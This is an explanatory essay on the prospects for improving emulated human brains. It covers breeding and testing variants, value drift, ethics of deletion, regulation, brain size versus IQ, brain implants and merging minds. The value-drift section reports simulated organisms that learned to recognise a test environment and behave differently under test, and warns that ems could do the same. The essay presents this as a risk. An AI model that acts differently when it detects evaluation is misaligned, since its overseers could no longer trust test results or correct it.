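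Artificial neural networks offer some evidence on learned skills. In 2022 Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues took an image-recognition network, trained several copies of it further with different settings, and averaged their connection strengths. The average often did better than the best single copy. When researchers merge copies trained for different tasks, however, the result usually does each task somewhat worse than the copy that specialized in it. So Hanson's objection seems right about specialists but weaker for copies that have all learned the same job. Even where the objection holds, owners could still run a separate breeding line for each important occupation, though this would be more expensive. Hanson accepts that all the workers in one range of tasks would probably be copies of a single intensely trained em.

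Hanson also objects to Shulman's assumption that values are easy to share. He argues that in both nature and human organisations, sharing values works mostly on small scales, in a single brain or a team, and much less well in a species or a nation. Evolution has already made people fairly good at being loyal team members, so he expects that making them more loyal would weaken something else, such as mental agility. He also thinks contracts could achieve most of what shared values would. Before copying itself, an em could agree that each copy will start with certain resources and will end when it can no longer pay to live.

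A contract of this kind suits temporary copies of an unaltered em, who remember signing it and still have the signer's character. It suits experimental variants less well, because an edit might change the attitudes that made the original willing to agree. The owners would then have to delete somebody who objects.

### How long does a sanity test take?

A week of testing can show whether a variant solves problems, but not whether it will still be sane in ten years. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, notes that some modifications could cause unseen problems in the long term, and suggests testing each copy intensively over an extended period. The length of these tests may affect the pace of breeding more than anything else, because it adds to the calendar time each generation takes.

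| Subjective length of the test | At 5 times human speed | At 1,000 times human speed |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 34 hours | 10 minutes |
| One year | 73 days | 9 hours |
| Ten years | 2 years | 4 days |

Testing all 1,000 variants for a subjective year would cost about $70 billion. Testing them all for a week and then only the best 20 for a year would cost about $2.7 billion. It would also make the final choice more reliable, but each generation would take about 75 days, so the owners could complete fewer than five a year. If each trial lasted ten subjective years, it would take four decades to run the twenty or so generations after which Garland's mice stopped improving.

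Detecting rare failures requires large trials as well as long ones. If 300 copies of a new em live through varied situations and none breaks down, the owners can be about 95% confident that the breakdown rate is below 1%. At today's prices, a one-year trial of that size would cost $21 billion. The trial might still be worth the cost if the em will have a million copies, since a 1% rate would mean 10,000 breakdowns.

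Even the unaltered em might be a poor starting point. Djbinder thinks small errors in emulation might produce someone "effectively drunk or insane", and *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* also warns about the extreme situation an uploaded person would be in. If the unaltered em is already slightly disturbed, comparing variants with it won't reveal the fault.

### Value drift

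Breeding can change motives as easily as abilities. In 1959 Dmitry Belyaev began a Soviet experiment that bred silver foxes for tameness. By the tenth generation, 18% of the pups belonged to the tamest class, which whimpered for human attention and licked the experimenters like dogs. Belyaev's team meant to change the foxes' temperament, but an em's breeders might change its motives by accident, because an em that cares only about work will tend to score well on tests of work.

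The breeders could also test for values and reject any variant whose values seem to have changed. This would make selection for ability much weaker. If only one variant in ten passes, and passing is unrelated to ability, they are choosing the most able of 100 instead of 1,000. The gain per generation falls from 0.62 standard deviations to 0.25, so the programme needs two and a half times as many generations to get the same result.

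The variants that pass might also have changed in ways that the test misses. The computer scientist Charles Ofria tried to stop simulated organisms from evolving faster reproduction. His program measured each mutant's rate of reproduction in a separate test environment and removed any that were too fast. The population soon consisted of organisms that stopped reproducing when they received the test environment's inputs and reproduced quickly everywhere else. Ems would be much better than these simple programs at recognising a test. Shulman proposes combining psychological tests and staged situations with direct observation of the emulated brain, but the observation would help only as far as somebody could interpret it.

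Sotala describes a related danger when a mind edits its own motives. An em distressed by its friends' deaths might make itself believe they are still alive, and would then see no reason to undo the change.

The LessWrong contributor suggests making the generations long, so that each improved em has time to work out how to reduce further drift before the next round. Commenters disagreed about how bad a small amount of drift would be. One feared a powerful mind that kept the human desire for power, and perhaps some sadism, but had lost its compassion. The contributor replied that slightly changing the weight a mind gives to each goal might do little damage, since most pairs of goals don't directly conflict. The disagreement is about which changes selection would favour. Breeders who reward only output might get ems that have lost some interest in music or ems that have lost their compassion,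 which is a very different change.

### Making and deleting impaired minds

Twenty-four generations of 1,000 variants would create 24,000 minds and keep only a handful. Shulman expects most alterations of this kind to leave an em impaired or mentally ill. If ems can suffer, the programme would cause suffering on a scale that no ethics committee would approve for human volunteers.

Deletion and suffering are separate problems. Some people might not consider deletion death if a nearly identical copy survives. Shulman cites a 2009 survey in which philosophers considered a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Slightly more of them thought the person survives than thought the person dies. If deletion isn't death, deleting a copy that has existed for an evening is like forgetting a night of heavy drinking. The comparison gets weaker the longer a variant lives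 and the more its mind differs from the original's.

The owners could also store the failed variants instead of deleting them, in case they could be repaired later. An em takes up about 3.5 million gigabytes, which would cost very roughly $70,000 in hard disks, or 5% of the cost of testing it for a week. Storage would not change what the variants experienced during the test.

Scruples might not slow the first breeders much. The LessWrong contributor points out that early scanning will probably destroy the brain, so the first volunteers may be unusually willing to take risks. Of those, only the ones who aren't horrified by making broken copies of themselves will run the experiments. Both filters favour people who are less likely to be careful about value drift.

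### Law and competition

Governments could forbid the whole procedure. The genetic modification of human embryos is a partial precedent. In 2020 Françoise Baylis and colleagues found policies on the subject in 96 countries, of which 75 prohibited starting a pregnancy with a modified embryo. A court sentenced the Chinese scientist He Jiankui to three years in prison after he did this. Ems might have less protection if the law treated them as software, and an em that experimented on copies of itself could say that it had consented.

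Shulman doubts that such laws would last. If ems' wages fall to the cost of their hardware, even a modest gain in productivity lets one lineage outbid the others for computers, and the others can no longer afford to run. Under that pressure, ems might have to adopt changes that raise output but also raise the risk of insanity or altered values. Countries might also give up their bans to keep up with rivals, because if the economy doubled every few weeks, a country that allowed risky experiments could soon be far more powerful than one that banned them.

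The argument depends on when the experiments happen. While an em costs 40 to 200 times as much per hour as a senior professional, it isn't competing for ordinary jobs, and nobody goes bankrupt by refusing to alter it. Any early pressure to alter ems would come from rival governments or laboratories. Competition also discourages some kinds of recklessness, because an employer whose ems have breakdowns within a month loses customers. The market would therefore screen out faults that appear quickly and harm whoever pays for the work, but it would do much less to prevent harm that takes years to appear, or that falls on the variants themselves or on outsiders.

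A strong enough authority could hold competition back. The LessWrong contributor thought heavy regulation or a monopoly would be safer than leaving the technology open to everyone. Shulman suggests that rival powers could enforce a treaty with joint inspection teams of ems, returning the inspectors to an earlier saved state after each visit so that they couldn't carry secrets home. Inspection would be easiest while ems needed a lot of computing power, because a programme that needs 20 million H100-equivalents is impossible to hide. If ems needed a thousandth as much, the programme would need 20,000, which would fit in one ordinary data centre.

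## Does brain size limit how able an em can become?

The edits and breeding programmes described so far would leave an em with its original 86 billion or so neurons, in the same regions as before. If ability depends heavily on the number of neurons, those methods will eventually reach a limit that only a larger brain could raise. Nobody can enlarge a living adult's brain, but an em's owners could add as many neurons to the file as their hardware could hold.

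### What keeps human brains small

AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, an excerpt from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, lists the main obstacles to a larger biological brain. The skull has limited room, and a larger brain uses more energy, is harder to cool, and takes longer to develop and to send signals from one side to the other.

Yudkowsky (2013) notes in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that the brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. A baby's head also has to fit through the birth canal, which might be why nobody has a head three times the normal size. But he doubts that human brains are as large as birth allows, since some people have heads well above average size and Neanderthals may have had larger brains than ours.

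Signal delay sets a looser limit. Nerve fibres carry signals at no more than 120 metres per second. If any two parts of a brain had to exchange a signal and a reply within 10 milliseconds, the brain could therefore be at most 60 centimetres across, roughly four times as wide as ours. Most fibres are much slower, though, and fibres also take up room.

The space that connections take up may be the harder problem. If every unit in a network connects to every other, 10 units need 90 one-way connections and 20 units need 380. Larger brains avoid this by connecting each neuron to a smaller share of the others. Even so, *Evolution of the human brain* (Hofman, 2014) reports that doubling the volume of a folded mammalian brain multiplies its white matter, which consists of long-distance fibres, by about 2.4. White matter makes up 6% of the neocortex in hedgehogs and over 40% in humans. Hofman estimates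 that a brain built on the same plan would start to lose integration at about 2,800 or 3,500 cubic centimetres, depending on the model, which is between two and three times the size of ours.

### What would limit an em's brain

Hofman's limits don't carry over to an em. Its brain doesn't have to fit through a birth canal, and its simulated fibres take up no room. A connection between distant regions needs the same few bytes of memory as one between neighbours. The delay on each connection is a number in the file, so the owners could make signals to new regions arrive sooner than real fibres would allow.

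Real signals between chips travel at close to the speed of light, so by the same 10-millisecond standard, an em running at human speed could be about 1,500 kilometres across. At 1,000 times human speed, 10 subjective milliseconds last 10 microseconds, and the limit shrinks to 1.5 kilometres. An em therefore can't be both extremely fast and extremely large, although a big data centre fits within either limit.

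Energy is a worse problem for an em than for a person. A human brain runs on about 20 watts. An H100 chip draws up to 700 watts, so the 20,000 chips in the central estimate of *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* would draw up to 14 million watts. An em would not be limited by the energy a person can get from food, but someone would have to pay for far more electricity than a brain's 20 watts.

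The number of chips an em needs depends on its memory use, and synapses take up nearly all of that memory. Neurons have about 2,000 synapses each on average. If the new neurons had as many, an em with twice as many neurons would need twice as many chips and cost $80,000 an hour instead of $40,000. If every neuron instead stayed connected to the same share of the others, the number of synapses would quadruple and the cost would rise to $160,000 an hour. Doubling only the cortex, which has roughly 100 trillion of the brain's 170 trillion synapses, would add about 60% to the cost. The larger em would not have to run much slower, because each chip would hold as many neurons as before, but more chips would have to exchange spikes.

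The money needed to double an em's brain could instead pay for a second em, so enlargement is worthwhile only if one larger mind can do something that two ordinary minds can't. Sotala suggests that extra parallel hardware might work like a larger working memory, allowing a mind to pursue more trains of thought and weigh more considerations at once. People can hold only four or five items in mind at a time, and Bostrom similarly suggests that a mind that held more might immediately grasp relationships that humans have to work out step by step. This would be a gain in quality, because two ems who can each hold five items aren't equivalent to one who can hold ten.

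### Bigger brains and different wiring

The usual argument that brain size matters compares humans with apes. Human brains are about three and a half times as large as chimpanzee brains, and Bostrom takes the difference between the two species' achievements as a sign of what small changes in brain volume and wiring can do. According to Hofman, our ancestors' brains tripled in size over the past 2.5 million years. In 2007 Robert Deaner and colleagues found that among non-human primates, total brain size predicted ability better than brain size relative to body size.

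Yudkowsky makes a more careful argument from the same history. Suppose a mutation lets a brain do its usual work on 19% of the body's energy instead of 20%. If extra thinking had little value, or extra neurons added little thinking, natural selection would favor keeping the energy saving, and the brain would shrink. Our ancestors' brains grew instead, so better algorithms must have made extra neurons more worthwhile, much as cheaper lighting can lead people to spend more on light in total.

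This is good evidence that larger brains were useful while the algorithms were improving. An em's owners would add neurons to a brain whose algorithms stay the same, and Yudkowsky admits that the fossil record provides very little evidence about how much that would help. He thinks most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees is in the algorithms. If enlarging an early hominid's brain had been enough to produce a human, humans would probably have evolved much sooner, because strong selection can change an organ's size quickly.

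Wiring also changes with brain size. Ardesch, Scholtens and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Principles of White Matter Connectivity*, compared brain scans from 14 primate species whose brains varied 350-fold in size. The larger brains had sparser long-range connections, more steps between distant regions, tighter local clusters and greater differences between the left and right sides. If an em's owners doubled its neurons without rearranging its connections, its brain would be unlike any that has evolved.

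Childhood also became longer, and people began to build on what earlier generations had learned. Most of the difference between a modern physicist and someone living 50,000 years ago is cultural, since their brains are about the same size. Some animals have much larger brains than ours but lack our abilities. A sperm whale's brain is about five times as large. An African elephant has about three times as many neurons as a person, but nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, which mainly coordinates movement.

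### Brain size and IQ in people

Comparing people with one another avoids many of these problems, because all human brains are organised in much the same way. In 2005 Michael McDaniel pooled studies of 1,530 people who had taken intelligence tests and had their brains scanned. The correlation between brain volume and intelligence was 0.33 after a statistical correction and 0.29 without it, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Ten years later, Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues pooled data on 8,036 people, including unpublished results, and found a correlation of 0.24. The published results averaged 0.30 and the unpublished ones 0.17, which suggests that weak results often went unpublished.

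Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues (2022), in *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations*, repeated the analysis with more than 26,000 people and again found a correlation of 0.24. When they tried many defensible ways of choosing and combining the studies, the estimates ranged from 0.10 to 0.37.

*Are Bigger Brains Smarter?* (Nave, Jung and colleagues, 2018) may be the best single study. The researchers published their analysis plan in advance and controlled for height, age, sex and ancestry. Among 13,608 British adults, they found a correlation of 0.19 between brain size and scores on their main test. That test lasted only two minutes, and correcting for its unreliability raises the correlation to about 0.25. The review *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* reports 0.28 for 18,426 people from the same database, so 0.24 looks about right.

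A correlation doesn't show that larger brains make people cleverer. Richer parents, for instance, might give their children both better food and better schools. Comparing siblings avoids much of this problem. Lee, McGue and colleagues (2019), in *The causal influence of brain size on human intelligence*, found that the sibling with the larger brain tended to score higher. The correlation within families was 0.18 among 1,022 people with brain scans and 0.19 among 2,698 people with measured head circumferences. Earlier studies, with fewer than 100 people each, did not detect it.

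Genetic evidence also links brain size to ability. Lee and Morris (2025) describe a study by Jansen and colleagues that identified 24 genetic variants associated with brain volume. In all 24 cases, the version associated with a larger brain was also associated with a higher IQ. Of 243 variants associated with IQ, only 62% had matching effects on brain volume. That is what one would expect if size affects ability but many other things do too. The pattern among the brain-volume variants gets weaker in larger studies, however, and Lee and Morris suspect that total volume is a proxy for something more specific, such as the number of neurons in certain critical regions. If so, an em's owners would gain little by adding neurons elsewhere.

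Ability may also have some influence on brain size. In *The bidirectional effects between cognitive ability and brain morphology*, Korologou-Linden, Schuurmans and colleagues (2023) used genetic differences as a natural experiment. They estimated that one standard deviation of extra volume inside the skull raises ability by 0.22 standard deviations, and that in children, one standard deviation of extra ability raises volume by 0.40. However, effects of this second kind shrank in their adult data when they removed variants that seemed to act on size first. Overall, size probably has a real but small effect on ability.

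### What doubling the brain would predict

People's brain volumes have a standard deviation of about 10% of the average, so a brain of twice the average size is 10 standard deviations above it. With a correlation of 0.24, the predicted gain in ability is

10 × 0.24 = 2.4 standard deviations, or 36 IQ points.

Nave and colleagues' figures give a similar estimate. They found that 100 extra cubic centimetres were associated with 0.14 standard deviations more ability, so another 1,400 would predict a gain of about 2 standard deviations. With Pietschnig's lowest and highest correlations, the gain could range from 15 to 56 IQ points.

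All these figures assume that size causes the whole correlation and that the relationship stays a straight line far beyond the largest brain measured. Ability might instead rise by the same amount with each 10% increase in volume, so that each added neuron adds less than the one before. These two relationships are almost impossible to tell apart within the normal range of brain sizes.

| Size of brain | Predicted gain, straight line | Predicted gain, equal steps per 10% |
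|---|---|---|
| 20% above average | 7 IQ points | 7 IQ points |
| Twice the average | 36 | 26 |
| Ten times the average | 324 | 87 |

The difference is modest for a brain twice the size and enormous for one ten times the size. Nave and colleagues found that the relationship between brain size and ability seemed to weaken or vanish at the extremes, so even the few very large brains in the existing data give some reason for caution.

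A chimpanzee's brain is about 71% smaller than ours, so the straight line relating brain size to IQ predicts an IQ of about 74. A person with that score can talk, cook and follow a film, so most of the difference between us and chimpanzees must come from something other than brain volume.

The line also fails to predict how men and women compare. In Nave and colleagues' sample, men's brains were on average about 1.2 standard deviations larger than women's, which would predict a difference of more than 4 IQ points. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* reports that the sexes differ very little or not at all in average intelligence, probably because other features of the brain make up for size. Anyone enlarging an em would need to know what those features are.

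Even if the 36 points are right, doubling the brain would move an average person into the top 1%, which would not make the em superhuman. Choosing the best of 1,000 people to scan would gain more, at 3.24 standard deviations, without extra hardware. The two gains might add up, but on the bell curve roughly one person in 100 million would still match the combined result.

### Wiring new neurons into an adult

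According to AI Impacts' excerpt, it would be easy to try adding neurons to one area of an emulated cortex. Making them useful would be much harder, because a new neuron with no connections does nothing, and one with random connections adds noise to circuits that already work.

One solution might be to copy every neuron in a region along with its connections. Every neuron, including the copies, would then take each of its inputs from either the original cell or its copy, chosen at random. An original and its copy would fire at the same moments, so the em would behave much as it did before, and the number of synapses would only double. The random mixing is essential because if the copies took inputs only from other copies, the result would be two separate circuits, or two separate ems if the owners copied the whole brain. In 2015 Tianqi Chen and colleagues used a similar method to widen artificial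 neural networks without changing their output, and the wider networks then learned faster than ones trained from scratch.

The enlarged em would be no cleverer at first, since each copied cell would duplicate what the original did. It would improve only as learning made the two cells in each pair respond to different things, so the method needs accurate update rules. Programmers would also have to add a little randomness, or the two cells might keep changing in the same way.

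Experiments on mice suggest that adult brains can use new neurons. In 2016 Susanne Falkner and colleagues killed some of the neurons in adult mice's visual cortex and transplanted embryonic ones. Over about two months, the new cells matured, connected to the right regions and began to respond selectively to what the mice saw. However, these cells replaced lost neurons rather than adding to intact circuits.

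Adult mice naturally keep producing neurons in part of the hippocampus, and in 2011 Amar Sahay and colleagues increased the number that survived. The mice became better at telling two similar places apart but did no better on several other tests of learning. In 2014 Katherine Akers and colleagues found that mice were more likely to forget something if they produced more new neurons after learning it. An em with a newly enlarged hippocampus might therefore learn new material well but lose some of the expertise that made it worth copying.

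An adult brain may be able to use a new kind of input more easily than a new region. In 2009 Katherine Mancuso and colleagues gave two colour-blind adult monkeys the gene for a missing eye pigment, and about five months later the monkeys could tell red from green without any extra neurons. But people born blind who gain sight as adults often have lasting trouble recognising faces, which suggests that some skills have to start developing early.

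An em's owners might be able to restore the flexibility its cortex had in youth. In 2002 Tommaso Pizzorusso and colleagues used an enzyme to dissolve the protein nets around neurons in adult rats' visual cortex, and the cortex regained some of the flexibility it normally has only early in life. In an em, this change would be easy to confine to new tissue. If it spread to the old cortex, the em might start to overwrite what it already knew.

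### Growing a larger brain from infancy

The alternative is to enlarge the brain before it has learned anything. A newborn has most of the neurons it will ever have but is still forming most of its synapses, so extra neurons would have all of childhood to form useful connections. Young cortex is very adaptable. In 2000 Laurie von Melchner and colleagues rerouted nerves from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing, and the animals grew up able to see with it.

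Results from mice with enlarged brains are mixed. In 2014 Wei-Qun Fang and colleagues made mouse embryos produce extra neurons for the upper layers of the cortex, and the mice grew up with behaviour resembling autism. In 2021 Lei Xing and colleagues enlarged the cortex by giving mice a gene that only humans have, and these mice were better than ordinary ones at revising what they had learned. The number of neurons can't have been the only thing that mattered, and both groups also changed when and how the cells formed.

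Raising an infant em would take about as long as raising a child, in subjective time. For an adult, a reasonable guess is one to five subjective years, assuming that new neurons would take a month or two to integrate, as in mice, and that the em would then have to build new expertise around them.

| Method | Subjective time | At 5 times human speed | At 1,000 times human speed |
|---|---|---|---|
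| Enlarging an adult's cortex | 1–5 years | 73 days to 1 year | 9 hours to 2 days |
| Growing a larger brain from infancy | 20–25 years | 4–5 years | 7–9 days |

At $80,000 an hour and five times human speed, the adult would cost between $140 million and $700 million, and the child about $3 billion. A child with a doubled brain might also need longer than 25 years to grow up, since humans mature more slowly than chimpanzees.

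The child would be a new person, with none of the skills or memories of a gifted physicist. To make one, researchers would need a scan of an infant's brain and a model of how brains grow, which is much more than the update rules for an adult. They would also need ems to raise the child, because a biological parent would seem to move and talk in slow motion to an infant running at five times human speed. If the design were flawed, the researchers might not find out until the child was several years old, and they would then be responsible for a disabled person.

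For these reasons, the first attempts to enlarge an em's brain would probably be small additions to adult ems. Growing larger brains from infancy makes more sense in Hanson's mature em economy, where a childhood would take little more than a week of calendar time.

### How firm is the ceiling?

Brain size would probably limit how able the first ems could become. Doubling an em's brain would double its already enormous cost, and owners could get the same gain for less by scanning someone cleverer. But nothing in physics makes this limit permanent. If ems became 1,000 times cheaper, doubling an em's brain would add only $40 an hour, and its owners could afford to experiment.

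Brain size sets a firm limit on an em's ability only if an adult brain can't use extra neurons or if extra neurons stop helping soon after the human size. The transplants in mice are evidence against the first assumption. The weak correlation between brain size and IQ gives some support to the second.

Someone who thinks there is no ceiling has to assume much more, including that size causes ability and continues to do so far beyond the human range without better algorithms. They also have to assume that somebody can work out how to rearrange a brain's connections as it grows, which evolution did over millions of years. A large gain from size therefore depends on the understanding that Hanson expects ems to lack. A modest gain from a somewhat larger cortex might need only copied neurons, working update rules and time.

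Researchers may be able to test whether brain size limits ability long before anyone makes a human em. A mouse's brain is about 2,400 times smaller than ours, so an emulated mouse might need fewer than a hundred H100s. Researchers could double the size of an emulated mouse's cortex, give that mouse and an unaltered copy the same training, and see which one learned more.

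## How much ability would an em gain by connecting to other software?

An em's owners could give it better tools without changing its brain, just as a calculator lets a person multiply ten-digit numbers quickly. An em could connect to software at three depths. It could use programs through a virtual screen and keyboard, programmers could link a program directly to its simulated neurons, or they could add or replace a whole part of its mind.

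### A virtual screen and keyboard

An em running at human speed and working at a virtual desk reads and types no faster than a person does. It could use a program to get a proof and still be unable to follow it.

Unlike a person, an em can copy and pause itself. It could spend a year mastering a difficult program, then make a hundred copies with the same skill. Hanson expects short-lived copies, which he calls "spurs", to do most em work. Many would exist for about a subjective hour, finish one task and end. He estimates that using spurs would cut costs by a factor of two or three, but whatever a spur learned would be lost.

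A fast em also has more time to think between events. At 1,000 times human speed, an em supervising a power grid would have about 17 subjective minutes to consider each second of readings.

The same ratio makes ordinary software painfully slow.

| Wait | Calendar time | At 5 times human speed | At 1,000 times human speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply from a server on another continent | 0.15 seconds | 0.75 seconds | 2.5 minutes |
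| Short program | 1 second | 5 seconds | 17 minutes |
| Test of new code | 1 minute | 5 minutes | 17 hours |
| Overnight simulation | 10 hours | 2 days | 14 months |

An AI model that produces 75 words a second writes far faster than anyone can read, but to an em running at a thousand times human speed, it would seem to write four or five words a minute.

An em could pause while it waited for a program to finish, to avoid boredom, but the result would arrive no sooner. Suppose a job takes a person eight hours, including half an hour of waiting for programs. An em at five times human speed finishes in two hours, four times as fast as the person. An em at 1,000 times human speed does its own thinking in 27 seconds but still waits half an hour, so it finishes only about 16 times as fast as the person.

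Better computers might not close the gap, because extra chips can't speed up a program whose steps each depend on the one before. Hanson therefore expects ems to rely on parallel software and largely give up serial software. He also expects programmers to be among the faster ems, and thinks a very fast one might spend a subjective lifetime building a single system. At 1,000 times human speed, a fifty-year career would take 18 days. On today's chips, which allow about five times human speed at most, waiting for software would hardly matter.

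### Reading and writing neural signals

In a living person, a direct link to the brain requires surgery, and each electrode picks up signals from only a few neurons. In an em, a program could read every neuron's spikes and add spikes of its own. An em with such a link might recall a fact from a database as easily as its own name, or show a colleague a mental image without drawing it.

The link itself would need little extra memory. The corpus callosum, which joins the two halves of the brain, has 200 to 250 million fibres, according to *Coalescing Minds* (Sotala and Valpola, 2012). If programmers added that many fibres to an em and gave each one 2,000 synapses, the brain's average per neuron, the em would need about 0.3% more memory. The hard part is finding out what the brain's signals mean and getting the brain to use new ones. Brain-computer interfaces offer the best evidence on both.

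*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) reports on a man with ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses the body. Surgeons had placed 256 electrodes in the part of his cortex that controls speech, and software turned his attempts to speak into text. Over nearly two years he used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours with no researchers present, and kept a full-time job. He averaged 56 words per minute, compared with six or seven through a head-controlled mouse or a trained interpreter.

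*Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (2025) describes a harder test, in which three people with impaired speech only imagined saying sentences. In the tests below, both teams told people what to say so that the researchers could count the errors.

| Test | People | Words per minute | Words wrong | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempted speech, with sound | 1 | 31 | Under 1% | Up to 20 sentences a day, plus many months of earlier recordings |
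| Attempted speech, silent | 1 | 50 | 3.5% | The same |
| Imagined speech, 50-word vocabulary | 3 | No figure | 14–33% | Up to an hour, plus earlier recordings of attempted speech |
| Imagined speech, 125,000-word vocabulary | 2 | No figure | 26–54% | The same |

Everyday conversation was harder than the tests. Of the 183,060 sentences that Card's participant produced at home, he rated 53% exactly right as they first appeared. He corrected another 13% and rated 26% mostly correct.

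Other systems produce a voice directly. The Straits Times' *Brain implants give ALS patients the voice to speak and sing* (2026) describes one with a delay of only 10 milliseconds. Its speech was 94% intelligible on reanalysis. A second patient, a trained singer, used her implant to sing a scale. Paradromics, which makes a fully implanted device, announced in September 2026 that its first user had chatted with her grandchildren by phone.

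### What the implants imply for ems

These results have changed the lives of people who can't speak, but an em could already speak and type. *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment* puts natural conversation at 160 words per minute and typing on a phone at 36, so Card's participant, at 56 words per minute, communicated at about a third of the speed of talking. Picking one of 125,000 words takes about 17 bits of information, so 56 words per minute carries at most 16 bits per second. More electrodes might reduce the errors, but an implant that reads the brain's commands to the mouth can't be much faster than speech.

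Card and colleagues also compared a cursor that the man moved by imagining hand movements with one that followed his eyes. The neural cursor was faster with small targets, at 2.9 bits per second against 0.8. The eye tracker was faster with large targets, at 2.6 against 1.7, so a direct link to the brain is not automatically better than a good ordinary interface.

To gain much from a direct link, an em would need one that reads thoughts before they become words. More electrodes can't solve the problem of training such a link. Card's decoder learned from thousands of examples, each labeled with what the man was trying to say. Nobody can label a half-formed mathematical idea, because the person having it doesn't yet know what it is.

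Writing to the brain is less advanced than reading from it. *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces* points out that speech implants send nothing back to the user. Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* lists active trials of speech and device control, but the company's trial of restoring sight has yet to start. The cochlear implant is the main success so far. With only 16 to 22 electrodes on the auditory nerve, it lets many deaf people understand speech without lip-reading, usually after months of practice. That is encouraging, but the implant imitates a signal that the nerve would normally carry, and database records have no natural equivalent in the brain.

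Studies of brain implants offer some evidence on whether a brain can learn a completely new channel. In Card's study, the software did much of the adapting, retraining itself in the background as the man's signals drifted. The man also adapted, and his speed rose from about 30 words per minute to more than 50 when he switched from voicing words to mouthing them silently. In *Learning-related population dynamics in right and left dorsal premotor cortex* (2026), a paralysed man's patterns of neural activity grew more compact as he practised typing through an implant and improved.

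Experiments on monkeys show that such learning is harder when it requires unfamiliar patterns of neural activity. In 2014, Patrick Sadtler and colleagues let monkeys move a cursor with their neural activity, then changed how that activity moved the cursor. The monkeys adjusted within hours if the new mapping used patterns their neurons already produced, but mostly failed if it needed new ones. In 2019, Emily Oby and colleagues found that monkeys could learn new patterns over several days of training. An em could probably learn to use a new channel too, provided it had working update rules.

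### Do two brains use the same format?

A link that worked for one em might be useless to another. Neurons in different brains don't match one to one, and experience shapes each person's synapses differently. Duke University School of Medicine's *A new path for brain-to-speech tech* describes the need to collect data patient by patient as a major barrier to speech implants. In 2023 Jerry Tang and colleagues used up to 16 hours of brain scans per person to recover the gist of stories people were hearing. A decoder trained on other people's scans did barely better than chance.

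*BCIs and the ecosystem of modular minds*, an essay that describes itself as speculative, is much more optimistic. It argues that brains and large neural networks represent the world so similarly that a simple, mostly linear conversion could translate between them. If so, the only fundamental obstacle is the number of signals a device can read and write, and overcoming it would allow telepathy and downloadable skills.

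Later work by Tang gives this view some support. In 2025 he and Alexander Huth adapted a decoder trained on other people to a new person, using about an hour of that person's scans. Researchers could do this far more thoroughly with two ems by showing them the same films and recording every spike. This might work well for sights, sounds and the meanings of common words, which people learn from similar experiences. It would be harder for a physicist's private intuitions, since no film would reliably evoke them in someone else.

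Copies of one em avoid most of the problem because they start with identical neurons. Hanson suggests that ems could read the surface of each other's minds by putting matching brain areas into matching states. As copies learn separately, they have more to tell each other but become harder to connect.

### Adding a new module

The third depth of connection gives the em an ability it never had. Yudkowsky's 1999 plan started with the signals between brain regions, and it also covered adding new parts. Once programmers could read those signals, they could add further processing between regions. Next they could attach a new module, such as one for understanding neurons, that exchanges signals in the same format. Eventually they might replace an existing part. Yudkowsky compared the shared connection to a computer's bus, the set of wires that its components use to communicate. If someone documented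 that connection properly, engineers could design new components without understanding the old ones.

The plan sensibly reduces how much anyone has to understand, but the brain may not have a bus, meaning a shared channel that carries signals between its parts. Its regions connect directly to one another, and each connection may use a different format. A region's output may also be usable only by regions that developed alongside it.

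As an example of what a new module might do, Sotala takes up Yudkowsky's later idea of a "codic cortex", which would do for software something similar to what the visual cortex does for colour. The visual cortex recognises a blue object as blue in yellow light or red light, even though different light reaches the eye. In software, one program might call itself repeatedly and another might run a loop, both common ways to compute the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the previous two. A programmer has to work out that the two programs do the same thing, while an em with a codic cortex would simply see it.

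This would be a gain in quality, not just speed. A person can already ask a program to compare two pieces of code, but she gets answers only to the questions she asks, one at a time. The em would notice similarities it hadn't thought to ask about, just as people notice a friend's face in a crowd. But somebody has to build the codic cortex. An AI model that understands code could supply much of it, and the em would then need to learn what the model's signals mean.

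Sotala and Valpola think an added piece of cortex, or "exocortex", could integrate with the rest of the brain if it followed the same rules. Their case relies on the idea that all areas of the cortex run variations of one basic algorithm. As evidence, they cite people who learn to see through a device that presses patterns onto the tongue. The patterns feel like a tickle at first and later like seeing. They expect integration to resemble learning a skill or recovering from a brain injury, which takes at least days and more likely months or years.

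The assumption of a single algorithm is the weak point. If Hanson is right that the brain contains a great many separate mechanisms, each new module would need its own long research project. Sotala likewise says that the benefits of new modules and shared skills depend on how easy minds are to modify.

### Merging two minds

Sotala and Valpola also propose joining two people's brains. They reason from an operation for epilepsy in which surgeons cut the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that connects the brain's two halves. Some researchers believe this leaves two minds in one head, each with its own knowledge and attention. If cutting those fibres divides a mind, adding similar fibres between two brains might unite them. Sotala and Valpola think this would take at least millions of connections. In ems, connecting neurons in two different brains might be no harder than connecting two neurons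 in the same brain.

One example is an economist's mind merged with a physicist's. An idea in physics might solve a problem in economics, but the economist doesn't know enough physics to ask about it, and the physicist doesn't know that anyone needs it. The merged mind could notice the connection. The two couldn't easily find it through ordinary conversation, because one of them would first have to realise that the subject was worth explaining.

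A simple merger of two minds would probably have only one focus of attention, so it might get less done than two separate people. Sotala and Valpola suggest an exocortex that keeps several streams of thought separate but lets them all change the same synapses, so that each stream could draw on what the others had learned. No brain works this way, so the design would need new science as well as new connections.

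The evidence from surgery is also less clear than it once seemed. In 2017 Yair Pinto and colleagues tested two patients whose corpus callosum had been cut. The patients couldn't compare objects on opposite sides of their vision, but they could report an object on either side in words or with either hand. Pinto's group concluded that the operation had divided the patients' perception but not their consciousness. The Canadian conjoined twins Krista and Tatiana Hogan have brains linked by a bridge of tissue. Their family reports that each can sense some of what the other sees, yet they have separate personalities. Connecting two ems might therefore let them share sensations without giving either one the other's expertise.

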